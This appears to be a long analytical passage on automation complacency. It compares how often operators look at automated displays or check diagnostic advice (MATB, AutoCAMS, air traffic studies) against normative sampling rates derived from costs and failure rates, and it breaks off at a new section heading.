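An eye tracker records where the eyes point, and the researcher decides which of these records count as looks. In their 2018 experiment, Eisma and colleagues counted a look when the eyes rested for at least 40 milliseconds within a square slightly larger than the dial. They excluded eye movements that passed over a dial on the way to another. These rules are sensible, but 40 milliseconds is a tenth of the time Senders considered typical for reading an instrument. A researcher who required a longer look would report a lower rate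 from the same recording. The model and the measurement therefore need the same definition of a look, particularly if the model assumes that each look reveals any failure that is present.

Average rates can also hide long gaps. Suppose two operators each look 12 times an hour. One looks every five minutes. The other looks every two minutes for 22 minutes and then not at all for 38. If a failure begins at a random moment and persists, the first operator will find it after 2.5 minutes on average and the second after 12.4. The long gap may be justified if something more urgent happened elsewhere, so the analyst needs to know what the operator was doing during it.

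People can monitor a display without looking directly at it, so a recording of their eye movements can miss some of their monitoring. Eisma and colleagues cite a 1955 study by Senders and others, in which people could almost perfectly distinguish dial settings 45 degrees apart, even with the dial 40 degrees from their line of sight. In a pilot test for their own experiment, with larger dials and clearer thresholds, one person did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. Researchers can prevent this by hiding each display until the participant presses a button, but each look then takes more effort, so they must recalculate the normative rate.

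### A procedure for diagnosis

Since several of these choices have no single right answer, an analyst should calculate a range of normative rates:

1. Decide whom the diagnosis will judge. An operator, a training programme and an employer may each call for different costs and beliefs.
2. Define a failure, and establish how long it lasts and when a look comes too late to help. This determines whether to use a rule for persistent faults, brief faults or drifting readings.
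3. Set the lowest and highest defensible costs for a look and for a late or missed detection. Do this before examining how often the operator looked, and don't derive the costs from the operator's behaviour.
4. Set the lowest and highest defensible failure rates, using what the operator was told and what a good learner would have inferred.
5. Decide which human limits to allow for, and measure their effects separately where possible.
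6. Calculate the best rate for every combination of these choices, and keep the lowest and the highest.
7. Define a look, record the operator's looks, and report the gaps between them as well as the average. Check whether the operator could have used peripheral vision.
8. Call the operator complacent only if the observed rate is below the whole range, and sceptical only if it is above it. Within the range, give no verdict. In each case, report how much the operator's rate adds to the expected cost at both ends of the range.

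Suppose the treatment works had told its operator that damage to the river counts, which fixes the loss at £1,800 an hour. Defensible failure rates range from 0.0025 an hour, the manual's figure, to 0.04 an hour, the recorded rate. A look costs £1 if the analyst counts only the time it takes, and £4 if the operator also needs time to get back into the paperwork. The best interval between looks is then between 10 and 80 minutes, depending on which of these values the analyst uses.

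An operator who looks every two hours is complacent on every combination of these choices. How much this matters is less certain, because expected cost changes little near the optimum. The operator's expected cost is 8% above the minimum at the lenient end of the range and about six times the minimum at the strict end. An operator who looks once an hour is within the range, so the analyst cannot yet say whether that operator is complacent. Timing the interruptions might settle this. If it shows that a look costs only £1, the range narrows to between 10 and 40 minutes, and the hourly operator is complacent too.

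## Do operators of automated systems look less often than the optimum?

Answering this takes both an observed sampling rate and a normative one, and few experiments supply the pair. Senders and the Delft team compared people's looking with the Nyquist rate, which ignores failures and costs. The main comparisons with an optimum that includes costs are a 1972 experiment by Thomas Sheridan and William Rouse, which involved no failing automation, and a 2004 model of the MATB by Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto. Other researchers recorded where people looked while automation helped them, and for some of those results it is possible to work out a rough norm afterwards. (Experiments on AutoCAMS, where people check an aid's diagnoses, use a different standard.)

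### Eye movements in the MATB

Bagheri and Jamieson copied the 1993 MATB experiment as closely as they could and added an eye tracker. They recruited 24 people who had never used the simulation, trained them for ten minutes, and ran them through four half-hour sessions. The automation stayed highly reliable for six people, stayed unreliable for another six, and alternated for the other twelve. Nobody told the participants when they had missed a failure.

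People with constantly reliable automation again caught the fewest failures. They also waited longer between looks at the gauges than people in any other condition. Parasuraman's team had not noticed this difference on video. At least some of the gap in detection therefore probably came from how often people looked.

It is hard to say how much waiting time affected detection. Longer waits were associated with poorer detection (r = −0.57), so differences in waiting accounted for about a third of the variation in detection. Irregular timing and failures of recognition could both have contributed to the rest. The correlation also appears to be based on only 189 of the 288 ten-minute blocks that participants completed, and it treats blocks from the same person as independent.

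The Toronto experiment did not reproduce one awkward result from 1993, when people with constantly reliable and constantly unreliable automation detected failures similarly well. In Toronto, people with constantly unreliable automation looked at the gauges about as often as people whose automation alternated in reliability, and caught about as many failures. They looked more often than people with constantly reliable automation, and met seven failures every ten minutes rather than two.

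Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original in some detail missing from the published accounts. One possible difference is the instructions. Parasuraman's team told people to focus on tracking and fuel once automation took over the gauges, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson describe the three tasks as equally important. Both studies had few people in each condition, so neither result is strong evidence.

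The Toronto team also compared the constantly reliable condition with the alternating conditions, using only the blocks in which the alternating automation was also highly reliable. Everyone in this comparison faced two failures in ten minutes, but the people with alternating automation still caught significantly more of them. Like Parasuraman's team, the Toronto team concluded that a low failure rate alone could not explain the poor detection.

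That conclusion holds for the actual failure rate at the time, but people can only act on the rate they expect. Participants whose automation alternated in reliability had encountered an average of four and a half failures per block, and they had no obvious way to tell when a reliable block had begun. Under the square-root rule, someone who expects four and a half failures should look 50% more often than someone who expects two. Their better detection could therefore have been a sensible response to having encountered more failures.

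For people with constantly reliable automation, the time between looks lengthened over the first three blocks, then shortened from the fourth block onwards, towards that of the other groups. The lengthening would be expected if people were learning that the automation rarely fails. The shortening is harder to explain as learning about reliability, because the automation was no worse in the second hour than in the first. It also doesn't fit the usual account of complacency, in which long exposure to reliable automation makes people less and less watchful. The detection scores did not show this change.

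### The sampling model

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson assigned a cost to each person's whole strategy for dividing attention among the MATB tasks. This let them compare the strategy's overall efficiency with that of the best available strategy, instead of counting only missed failures.

They found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored at a higher cost than the others. But this group's monitoring became more efficient over time, which the pair judged inconsistent with blaming complacency for the group's poor performance.

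The finding about the best strategy counts against the idea that these people were calibrating their attention rationally. If the optimum did not depend on reliability, they had no reason to look less often when the automation was reliable, and doing so was an error.

A rough calculation shows when the optimal looking rate could be the same for both groups. The highly reliable automation missed a malfunction every 300 seconds on average, and the unreliable automation missed one every 86 seconds. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so the all-or-nothing rule for brief faults applies. Looking every ten seconds takes an average of 30 looks for each malfunction the reliable automation misses and 8.6 for each one the unreliable automation misses. Both groups should therefore look every ten seconds if overlooking a malfunction is more than 30 times as bad as having to look once, and neither should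 look at all if it is less than 8.6 times as bad. Between those values, people with unreliable automation should look every ten seconds and people with reliable automation should ignore the gauges.

It seems plausible that people who treat the three tasks as equally important would spend more than 30 looks to catch one malfunction. If a look takes 0.4 seconds, 30 looks take 12 seconds away from tracking. But if checking all four gauges takes 1.6 seconds, 30 checks take 48 seconds, and a reasonable participant might think that too much for one gauge. The claim that the optimum was the same for everyone therefore depends on the assumed value of catching a malfunction relative to the time spent looking.

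Even if the two groups had the same optimum, they would have had very different incentives to find it. Suppose a miss carries the same penalty as 40 looks. The table gives the total penalty for three strategies as a percentage of the lowest possible total.

| Strategy | Reliable automation | Unreliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| Look every 10 seconds (best) | 100% | 100% |
| Look every 20 seconds | 117% | 283% |
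| Never look | 133% | 467% |

Never looking at the gauges raises an operator's losses to only a third above the minimum when the automation is reliable, but to more than four times the minimum when it is unreliable. People with reliable automation could therefore have looked much less often than the model's optimum without losing much more, and without feedback on their misses they had little chance of discovering if they were looking too rarely.

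Whether the gain in efficiency counts against complacency depends on how complacency is defined. If it is a habit that grows with exposure to reliable automation, the gain is evidence against it, and Bagheri and Jamieson were right to object. Under Moray's definition, later improvement doesn't matter. Given the longer waits in the eye-movement data, the extra cost probably came at least partly from looking too rarely. On that reading, the participants were complacent early on and became less so.

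The improvement suggests that people moved towards a better strategy with practice, which supports the case for rational monitoring in a weaker sense but does not make their early strategy a good one.

### Trust and self-confidence

After each session, Bagheri and Jamieson asked participants to rate how much they trusted the automation. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or change over the sessions. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as another reason to doubt that people with constantly reliable automation were complacent. This is weak evidence because the test had a power of only 0.3, so it would have missed a real difference of the size they were looking for about 70% of the time.

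People who trusted the automation more waited longer between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and caught fewer failures (−0.39). The Toronto team interpreted these correlations as effects of trust on monitoring. The influence could also run the other way, since people who seldom look see few failures and so have little reason to lose trust.

People with constantly reliable automation had the least confidence in their monitoring, although the difference between groups was not quite statistically significant. The team suggested that these people knew the automation was imperfect and suspected they were missing some of its failures, which might be why they later looked more often. If so, the NASA coding manual's word "self-satisfaction" describes them badly.

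What people know about the automation also seems to affect how well they monitor it. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation whose reliability depended on the circumstances. People monitored it less well when nobody had explained how it behaved.

### Looking at four levels of reliability

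If people calibrate how often they look to the automation's reliability, they should look progressively less as it improves. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested this with 65 students, who did the three MATB tasks for half an hour while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. One group had no alarm. In the other four groups, a red alarm signalled 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 malfunctions, but the student still had to find the affected gauge and press its key.

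Students with the two most reliable alarms spent the smallest share of their time looking at the gauges. Those with the least reliable alarm looked more as the session went on, until they were looking about as much as students with no alarm. Almost all of this change occurred while no alarm was showing, when students had to decide whether to trust that nothing was wrong.

Onnasch and colleagues did not calculate an optimal rate, but their detection scores allow a partial test. They reported the share of all malfunctions that the student and the alarm caught between them. If students dealt with every malfunction the alarm announced, the scores imply the following results for an average ten-minute block.

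| Malfunctions announced | Malfunctions not announced | Share of unannounced malfunctions caught | Malfunctions left uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 11 of 16 | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 12 of 16 | 4 | 70% | 1.2 |
| 14 of 16 | 2 | 46% | 1.1 |
| 15 of 16 | 1 | 33% | 0.7 |

An experimenter who scored only the unannounced malfunctions would conclude that better alarms made students complacent, because the share they caught fell from 70% to 33%. But the rule for brief faults and random looks predicts such a fall. At the best rate, the share of faults missed is c/(λMD). Multiplying by the failure rate, λ, gives the number of faults missed per second:

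c/(MD)

A eutactic (optimally sampling) monitor who looks at random moments should miss the same number of faults however reliable the system is, until faults become so rare that looking is no longer worthwhile. This is because an extra look helps only if it catches a fault that the other looks would miss, and the chance of that depends on how many faults are being missed.

The four groups with alarms came fairly close to this pattern. They left between 0.7 and 1.5 malfunctions uncaught in each block, and overall detection did not differ significantly among them. This is some of the better evidence that people sensibly adjust how often they look to reliability. It does not show that the groups looked often enough, because nobody knows how much effort a look took or how much a miss mattered to them. A group that undervalued the gauges could still adjust its looking in the right proportions.

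The students with no alarm missed 4.3 malfunctions, nearly four times the average for the groups with alarms. Unless each look took them much more time or effort, they looked too rarely or the others looked too often. Researchers usually measure reduced looking against how often people look under manual control, and this result gives some reason to doubt that that rate is a good baseline.

The estimate for the most reliable alarm is also fragile. The 13 students who used that alarm met only 39 unannounced malfunctions in total. If they failed to deal with 2% of the announced ones, they must have caught 63% of the unannounced ones instead of 33%.

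Overtrust does not seem to explain the reduced looking. Students with the most reliable alarm estimated that it caught 87% of malfunctions, when it actually caught 94%. They thought it missed about twice as many malfunctions as it did, yet they still gave the gauges relatively little attention.

The tracking scores are evidence that students with the most reliable alarm neglected the gauges. By the last block, these students spent more time looking at the tracking task than students with no alarm, but tracked no better. Their average error was 130 units, against 125 for students with no alarm. If the extra looks at tracking achieved nothing, they could have looked at the gauges instead without tracking any worse, and should have done so.

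Onnasch and colleagues suggested that the alarms had not improved tracking because the students were already tracking as well as they could, so extra attention made no difference. If so, the students had attention to spare. The remaining defence is that moving the eyes back and forth takes effort that tracking error does not measure.

Other results from the same experiment conflict on how much looking at the gauges harms tracking. As students with the least reliable alarm shifted their attention to the gauges, their tracking error rose from 118 to 127. Students with no alarm also shifted their attention to the gauges, but their error fell from 132 to 125. Practice probably helped both groups, and it may have hidden some harm to tracking in the group with no alarm.

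### Controllers who missed a conflict

Students in a half-hour simulation may not behave like professionals. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers were better at detecting a conflict without the aid than with an aid that failed to warn of it. Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, cite this result as evidence that manual work can outperform imperfect automation. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than without it.

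This links the misses to looking, which detection scores alone could not do. It also makes it less likely that the controllers missed the conflict only because they looked at it without recognising it. But an aid that finds conflicts is supposed to free controllers from some radar watching, so a fall in looking is partly a sign that it worked. To show under-sampling, Metzger and Parasuraman would have needed a minimum rate at which the controllers should have looked. That rate depends on how long a conflict stays detectable, how often the aid misses one, and what else the controllers could do with the time.

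Selecting the controllers who missed the conflict can also exaggerate the fall in looking. For example, controllers might look at the relevant aircraft at random moments, four times on average while a conflict develops, and recognise it on 40% of looks. The aid has no effect on how often they look. Those who happen to look fewer times are more likely to miss the conflict, so the ones who miss it will have looked only 2.4 times on average. Compared with the average of four without the aid, they will seem to have cut their looking by 40%. This bias arises if the count of looks covers the period in which the controllers missed the conflict. Comparing all the controllers with and without the aid would avoid it.

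### Looking too often

Sheridan and Rouse had a complete norm because they set the costs themselves. Their participants had to predict a randomly varying signal. They chose when to take a reading and where to set a control, and could wait as long as they liked. Each reading had a cost, and so did the squared difference between the signal and the control setting. The experimenters knew how the signal varied, so they could calculate the best interval between readings and compare it with the one each participant chose.

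Participants departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose long intervals even when these were best. In Moray's terms, they were sceptical, and paid for readings that were not worth the price.

A sceptical supervisor who reads a signal too often can lose more than one who never reads it. In the earlier invented example, the supervisor resets a control after each reading, and each reading adds 9 units of loss. The best interval is then 39 seconds, with an average loss of 0.98 units per second. Reading every 15 seconds raises the average loss to 1.08 units per second, compared with 1.00 for never reading.

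Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the task for which each participant's behaviour would have been almost optimal. The supervisor who looks every 15 seconds, for instance, would be right to do so if a reading cost 4.4 units instead of 9, or if the signal's variance were twice as large. Carbonell's group had already proposed fitting costs to behaviour, but Sheridan and Rouse knew the true values, so they could compare fitted and true values to measure the error that fitting alone would hide. This method does not show whether the supervisor undervalues the cost of a reading or overestimates how much the signal varies, but asking the supervisor to estimate the variation would help.

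The experiment is good evidence against a general human tendency to look too rarely. Senders's students and the Delft students also looked at the slowest dials more often than the Nyquist rate required. If people dislike long gaps between looks, they might check very reliable automation too often.

The Toronto participants with reliable automation apparently did the opposite, and a difference between the tasks may explain why. In Sheridan and Rouse's task, every reading improved the next prediction. If a MATB participant with reliable automation looked at the gauges every ten seconds, about one look in 30 would reveal a malfunction the automation had missed, and the other 29 would seem useless.

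## Do people check automated advice as much as they should?

An advisory aid makes one part of supervision easier because its user knows when to look. People in the MATB had to keep deciding whether to check the gauges. When an aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, the user only has to decide how much evidence to examine before believing it. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used this simpler situation to answer Moray and Inagaki directly. They worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis and counted how many of them people opened.

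### AutoCAMS

Their experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep the cabin's air within set limits and run automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis and a list of actions. The operator acknowledges the alarm, controls the faulty subsystem by hand and orders a repair from a menu. If the diagnosis was right, the repair takes 60 seconds and the aid reports success.

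The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can record everything the operator consults. As side tasks, the operator also notes down a reading every minute and clicks as fast as possible on a symbol that appears about once a minute.

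Under the Berlin team's norm of complete verification, the operator opens every reading relevant to a diagnosis before ordering the repair. An operator who opens three of five relevant readings scores 0.6. A score of 1 counts as no complacency, and 0 as extreme complacency.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes the first of two experiments that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008. The researchers told all participants that an automated diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check every diagnosis. One group received only this warning, while the other also saw the aid give some wrong diagnoses during training. Participants opened fewer readings than the norm required, but those who had seen the aid's errors opened more than those who had only been warned. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it.

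### The companion study

The second experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, changed the kind of failure people met in training. During training, all the aid's diagnoses were correct, but for half the participants it failed to announce two of the ten faults. The 23 engineering students whose results were analysed knew how to verify a diagnosis, because they had spent four hours on an earlier day learning to find and manage faults by hand. They then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed 11 correctly, failed to announce two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

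Over the first nine faults, students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. At the final fault, 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair. The 2010 review gives 18 of 24, but the researchers had excluded one student for not following instructions. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. This is good evidence that habitual checking protects people, although a few students opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

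The error rates in the two experiments differ greatly, and the training explains only part of the gap. Even if the two groups in the first experiment were the same size, and everyone who followed the wrong diagnosis came from the group that had only been warned, that group's error rate would have been 42%, still far below the 74% in the second experiment. Chance probably contributed, because both samples were small. The wrong diagnosis in the second experiment may also have been harder to detect. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the error rate depends as much on that diagnosis as on the students.

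Seeing the aid miss faults made students watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more. They opened 19 readings a minute in those periods, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. They were also much better at noticing the first fault that the aid failed to announce, with about 18% letting it become critical, compared with 80% of the others. When the second unannounced fault occurred, about a fifth of each group missed it.

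The extra readings alone can't explain that first difference. If readings came at random moments and any of them could reveal the fault, opening a third more would reduce an 80% miss rate only to about 74%. Students who had seen the aid miss faults probably looked at more useful readings, or were quicker to suspect a fault when a reading seemed odd. These quiet periods also had no norm, so nobody can say whether 14 readings a minute was too few.

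Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier report that found the reverse pattern. Trainees given wrong diagnoses during training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely between alarms. People seem to keep separate estimates of how often an aid misses faults and how often it misdiagnoses them. Bahner and colleagues called this desirable because it lets people trust each function as much as its reliability warrants.

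A eutactic monitor would also treat the aid's fault announcements and its diagnoses separately if they failed for unrelated reasons. But if one bad sensor could cause both missed faults and wrong diagnoses, a missed fault should make people doubt the next diagnosis too. Before the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, every student had worked through two faults that it failed to announce, and most still followed its advice.

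### What a complete check is worth

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the AutoCAMS results that a rational strategy for using limited attention "can be ruled out" as the reason people check less. The results would support this if a rational person would fully verify every diagnosis, but a rational person would do so only if checking took no time or effort, or if errors were common or serious enough to justify it.

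In a hypothetical example, a complete check takes 10 seconds and always exposes a wrong diagnosis, and following a wrong diagnosis wastes 300 seconds. If 2% of diagnoses are wrong, not checking wastes an average of 6 seconds per diagnosis, so a 10-second check isn't worth making. If 20% are wrong, not checking wastes an average of 60 seconds, so the check is well worth making. The break-even error rate is 10/300, or 3.3%.

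| Share of diagnoses that are wrong | Cost of never checking, per 100 diagnoses | Cost of checking them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 4.3% | 1,300 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 8.3% | 2,500 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 20% | 6,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |

Never checking is extremely complacent in all four rows under the norm of complete verification, but under the standard of total cost it is right in the first row and increasingly wrong in the others.

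The two middle rows come from the companion study. The aid misdiagnosed one of the 12 faults it announced during the test, or 8.3%. But the misdiagnosis came last, so students had to judge the aid by its earlier successes. A student who had only been warned had by then seen 21 correct diagnoses, ten in training and eleven in the test, and no errors. If this student had begun by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, they would have put the chance of an error next time at 1 in 23, or 4.3%. With the invented costs, they should still have checked.

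The answer changes if an error does less harm. At an error rate of 4.3%, a 10-second check is worthwhile only if an error wastes more than 230 seconds. A student who ordered the wrong repair could presumably tell about a minute later, when no success message appeared. If that minute were the only loss, a check would have to take less than 2.6 seconds to be worthwhile. Students opened a reading every three or four seconds in quiet periods, so even one reading would have taken more time than it saved. They had no financial reason to check either, because they received €40 however well they did.

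On a real spacecraft, though, a life-support fault left unrepaired for a minute could be catastrophic. In that case, operators would be right to check all the automated advice at almost any error rate.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a general version of the argument for people who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Suppose a correct answer earns *g*, a wrong one loses *b*, and working out an answer costs *e* in effort. If the person would be right with probability P_H and the AI is right with probability P_AI, accepting the AI's answer is rational when

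(P_H − P_AI)(g + b) ≤ e

If a person working alone would be right 95% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and each answer earns 10 cents if right and loses 10 cents if wrong, working alone earns an average of one extra cent per answer. A person who would rather give up that cent than do the work should accept the AI's answer, even knowing it is less likely to be right. *When Thinking Pays Off* calls this overreliance because it judges by accuracy. Moray would call the same person eutactic if the payoffs and the person's effort were the right things to count.

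Checking everything can also become wasteful as an aid improves. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculated when a user should confirm the work of an AI agent that edits an image in 16 steps. When each step had at most a 70% chance of being correct, the best plan included a check after nearly every step. The best number of checks fell sharply as reliability rose. At 70% per step, an agent has about one chance in 300 of completing all 16 steps without an error. At 99%, it has an 85% chance, and a norm of checking every step would waste the user's time.

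### Half a check

Accounting for the effort of checking weakens Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, but it doesn't explain why students opened 60% of the relevant readings. In the example above, the best choice is to check everything or nothing. Stopping partway makes sense only if the first few readings are enough to catch most wrong diagnoses.

Suppose there are five relevant readings, and each exposes half of the wrong diagnoses that the earlier ones missed. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong and accepting a wrong one wastes 600 seconds, the first reading saves 15 seconds on average, the second 7.5, the third 3.8 and the fourth 1.9. A person who needs 3.5 seconds per reading should open three of the five and stop. This optimal checker would score 0.6, the same as the students' average.

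But this person would also catch seven wrong diagnoses in eight, whereas only about a quarter of the students caught theirs. Partial checks seem to have protected the students much less than the example assumes. If so, we can fault how they checked without knowing how serious an error is relative to the effort of checking. When opening half the readings exposes less than half of the errors, a person can always do better by checking everything or nothing. Checking everything is better if errors are serious enough to justify the effort, and checking nothing is better if they aren't.

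Three or four of the students opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis. If all six who caught it also opened everything, a complete check worked about 60% to 67% of the time. With the same number of clicks, students could then have checked 60% of diagnoses completely, ignored the rest, and caught roughly 36% to 40% of wrong diagnoses, rather than the 26% they did catch.

This is probably the best evidence in the AutoCAMS experiments that people checked badly, but it is weak. With only 23 students and one wrong diagnosis each, the difference between 26% and 40% could easily be chance. The 60% figure also comes from the first nine faults, and students may have checked the last one less. They may also have opened some readings to control the faulty subsystem rather than to verify the diagnosis, and the click log doesn't show which readings were for which purpose.

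A better experiment would give each person many wrong diagnoses and identify which readings expose them. Researchers could then calculate the value of each further reading and see whether people stop when another is no longer worth taking.

### What the instructions settle

The Berlin team has a good reply to the objection that checking takes effort, because they told participants to cross-check every diagnosis. That instruction implied that the experimenters considered each check worth the effort. Anyone who skipped checks because they found them tedious was therefore following a different standard from the one they were given. By the experimenters' standard, most participants were complacent, and unlike the MATB participants, they had not been asked to concentrate on something else.

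However, an instruction to cross-check a diagnosis does not clearly require opening every relevant reading, and a student who opened three of five may have thought that was enough. The students also had to control the faulty subsystem and keep up with two side jobs, and nobody told them how long they could delay a repair to check more fully.

People can also be told how much to check and still not do it. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave people instructions designed to make them more or less attentive to a simulated process. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed just as a new fault occurred. People became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. When people check poorly, a manager may therefore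 achieve very little by repeating the instruction to check.

Parasuraman and Manzey were right if they meant that participants did not follow instructions. But neither experiment established what participants stood to lose by checking or not checking, so it would go too far to claim that their checking could not have been sensible.

### Do people respond to error rates and costs?

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how people respond to alarms of varying reliability, with and without a chance to check them. When at most half of the alarms were genuine and people could not check them, most people left many alarms unanswered. Letting them check an alarm's validity greatly reduced this problem, however much effort a check took, though the workload from other tasks did make a difference.

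The result for effort seems to count against the idea that people weigh the burden of each check, unless even the harder checks took little effort. The result for workload supports that idea, because a check is a greater burden when other work is waiting. Perhaps people are more aware of neglecting another task than of making a few extra clicks.

Recent studies of people checking AI output have the same problem as AutoCAMS. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI to draft clinical documents, found a mean verification rate of 70%, although most users had seen clinically relevant errors. According to the paper's discussion, these users may have been complacent, or they may have concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong.

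The second explanation requires people to have some idea where the errors are. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how people verified correct and incorrect answers from a language model. Without a display of the model's uncertainty, there was no significant difference. With one type of display, people searched the web to check 34% of incorrect answers and 16% of correct ones. A rational checker would respond to a useful warning in this way, but the comparison doesn't show whether 34% was enough. The AutoCAMS students had no comparable sign that the last diagnosis was less certain than the others.

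Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts with AI predictions made less effort when the AI was confident. This is sensible if confident predictions are usually right, though it may look like complacency. But people also gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. The same person can therefore put too little work into their own judgement and still trust it too much.

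*Counting the Bandages* (2026) specified both the time a check takes and the time lost to a missed error, which AutoCAMS did not, but its checkers were AI systems, so its results are not direct evidence about people. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, each of which needed nine lookups to verify completely. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A complete check therefore counted as 27 minutes and could prevent a loss of 600 minutes, so it was worth making when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. It used partial checks too little, and although they had some value in this task, the resulting loss was small.

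The same design would work with people. Researchers at Clemson University registered a trial for August to October 2026, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which people count objects in images with and without an AI's recommendation. The trial varies the penalty for a wrong answer and asks people how accurate they think the AI is. If people facing larger penalties rely on the AI less than others who think it is equally accurate, that would be evidence that they take the penalty into account. To show that people check as much as they should, the researchers would also need to measure the time and effort it takes to count the objects again.

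## Can a person look often enough and still miss a failure?

The square-root rule and the rule for brief faults both assume that one look reveals any failure present. If people can look at a failure without noticing it, someone can look at exactly the right rate and still monitor poorly. Many researchers who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, think this happens because attention fades or wanders during a watch even while the eyes keep going to the right places. Moray's definition of complacency doesn't cover this problem, because it concerns only how often a person looks.

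Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested the idea in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997). They moved the MATB's gauges from their own window onto the tracking display, so that anyone keeping the target centred was also looking towards the gauges. People still detected malfunctions less well when automation handled the gauges than when they did so by hand.

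Missed failures therefore can't be due only to the need to move the eyes between windows. The result is weaker evidence against rational monitoring, because reading a gauge may take attention away from tracking even when the eyes stay still. Failures are also rarer under automation, so someone who knows this has a reason to give the gauges less thought, wherever they are on the screen.

### Opening a reading without taking it in

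AutoCAMS provides more direct evidence, because it records every reading the operator opens. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that followed the Bahner studies. In the first, 42 engineering students worked with a diagnostic aid and another 14 worked by hand. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Eleven of these students had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

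The team had listed the readings needed to settle each diagnosis and called this list a model of "eutactic" sampling, Moray's term. By that standard the students checked well, opening about 93% of the necessary readings throughout. As they gained experience, they cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential. They also checked a little less thoroughly when a diagnosis took more steps to verify. This looks like a sensible way to save effort, but 11 students still accepted the wrong diagnosis after checking everything.

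Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it spent the same time as before. Both groups had spent equally long on each reading while the aid was right, so the first group probably looked longer because they had noticed the contradiction, and the second group did not necessarily miss it by looking too briefly. If so, an experimenter could not have predicted from the length of earlier looks who would miss it.

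In the second experiment, 88 students each had to accept or reject a wrong diagnosis from the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student decided, and the student then had to say which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the eleven who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped something necessary and five had opened everything. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, although it was much lower. The fifth remembered all the contrary evidence but could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis.

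Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and they cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode. Their own evidence comes mainly from four students. These students may instead have taken in the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. That seems less likely, because the experimenters questioned them immediately, but questions asked after a decision can't fully rule it out. An experimenter could ask for the reading before the student decides, although the question itself might make the student pay more attention.

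### How missed looks change the best rate

A normative rate can allow for looks that fail. Suppose each look reveals a persistent failure with probability q, regardless of what happened on earlier looks. The person waits T/2 on average for the first look after the failure begins, and each unsuccessful look adds another T. On average there are (1 − q)/q unsuccessful looks, so the average delay is T(1/q − 1/2). The best interval becomes

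T = √(2c/(λk)) × √(q/(2 − q))

In the earlier invented example, the best interval between looks was 49 seconds when every look succeeded. If only half of looks succeed, it falls to 28 seconds. Someone who looks every 40 seconds with that success rate is therefore complacent, but would be classed as sceptical if we assumed that every look succeeded.

Looking more carefully might work better than looking more often. At the best interval, the total cost is proportional to √(c(2 − q)/q), so a careful look that always succeeds beats a glance that succeeds half the time, as long as c for the careful look is less than three times c for the glance. If careful looking is more tiring than that, glancing is the better policy, so superficial looking can be rational.

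The formula assumes that each look is a fresh chance to notice the failure. A person who has already decided that the automation is right may misread every display in the same way, as some of the AutoCAMS students apparently did. Looking more often would then help very little, and no rate would be high enough.

### One failure in half an hour

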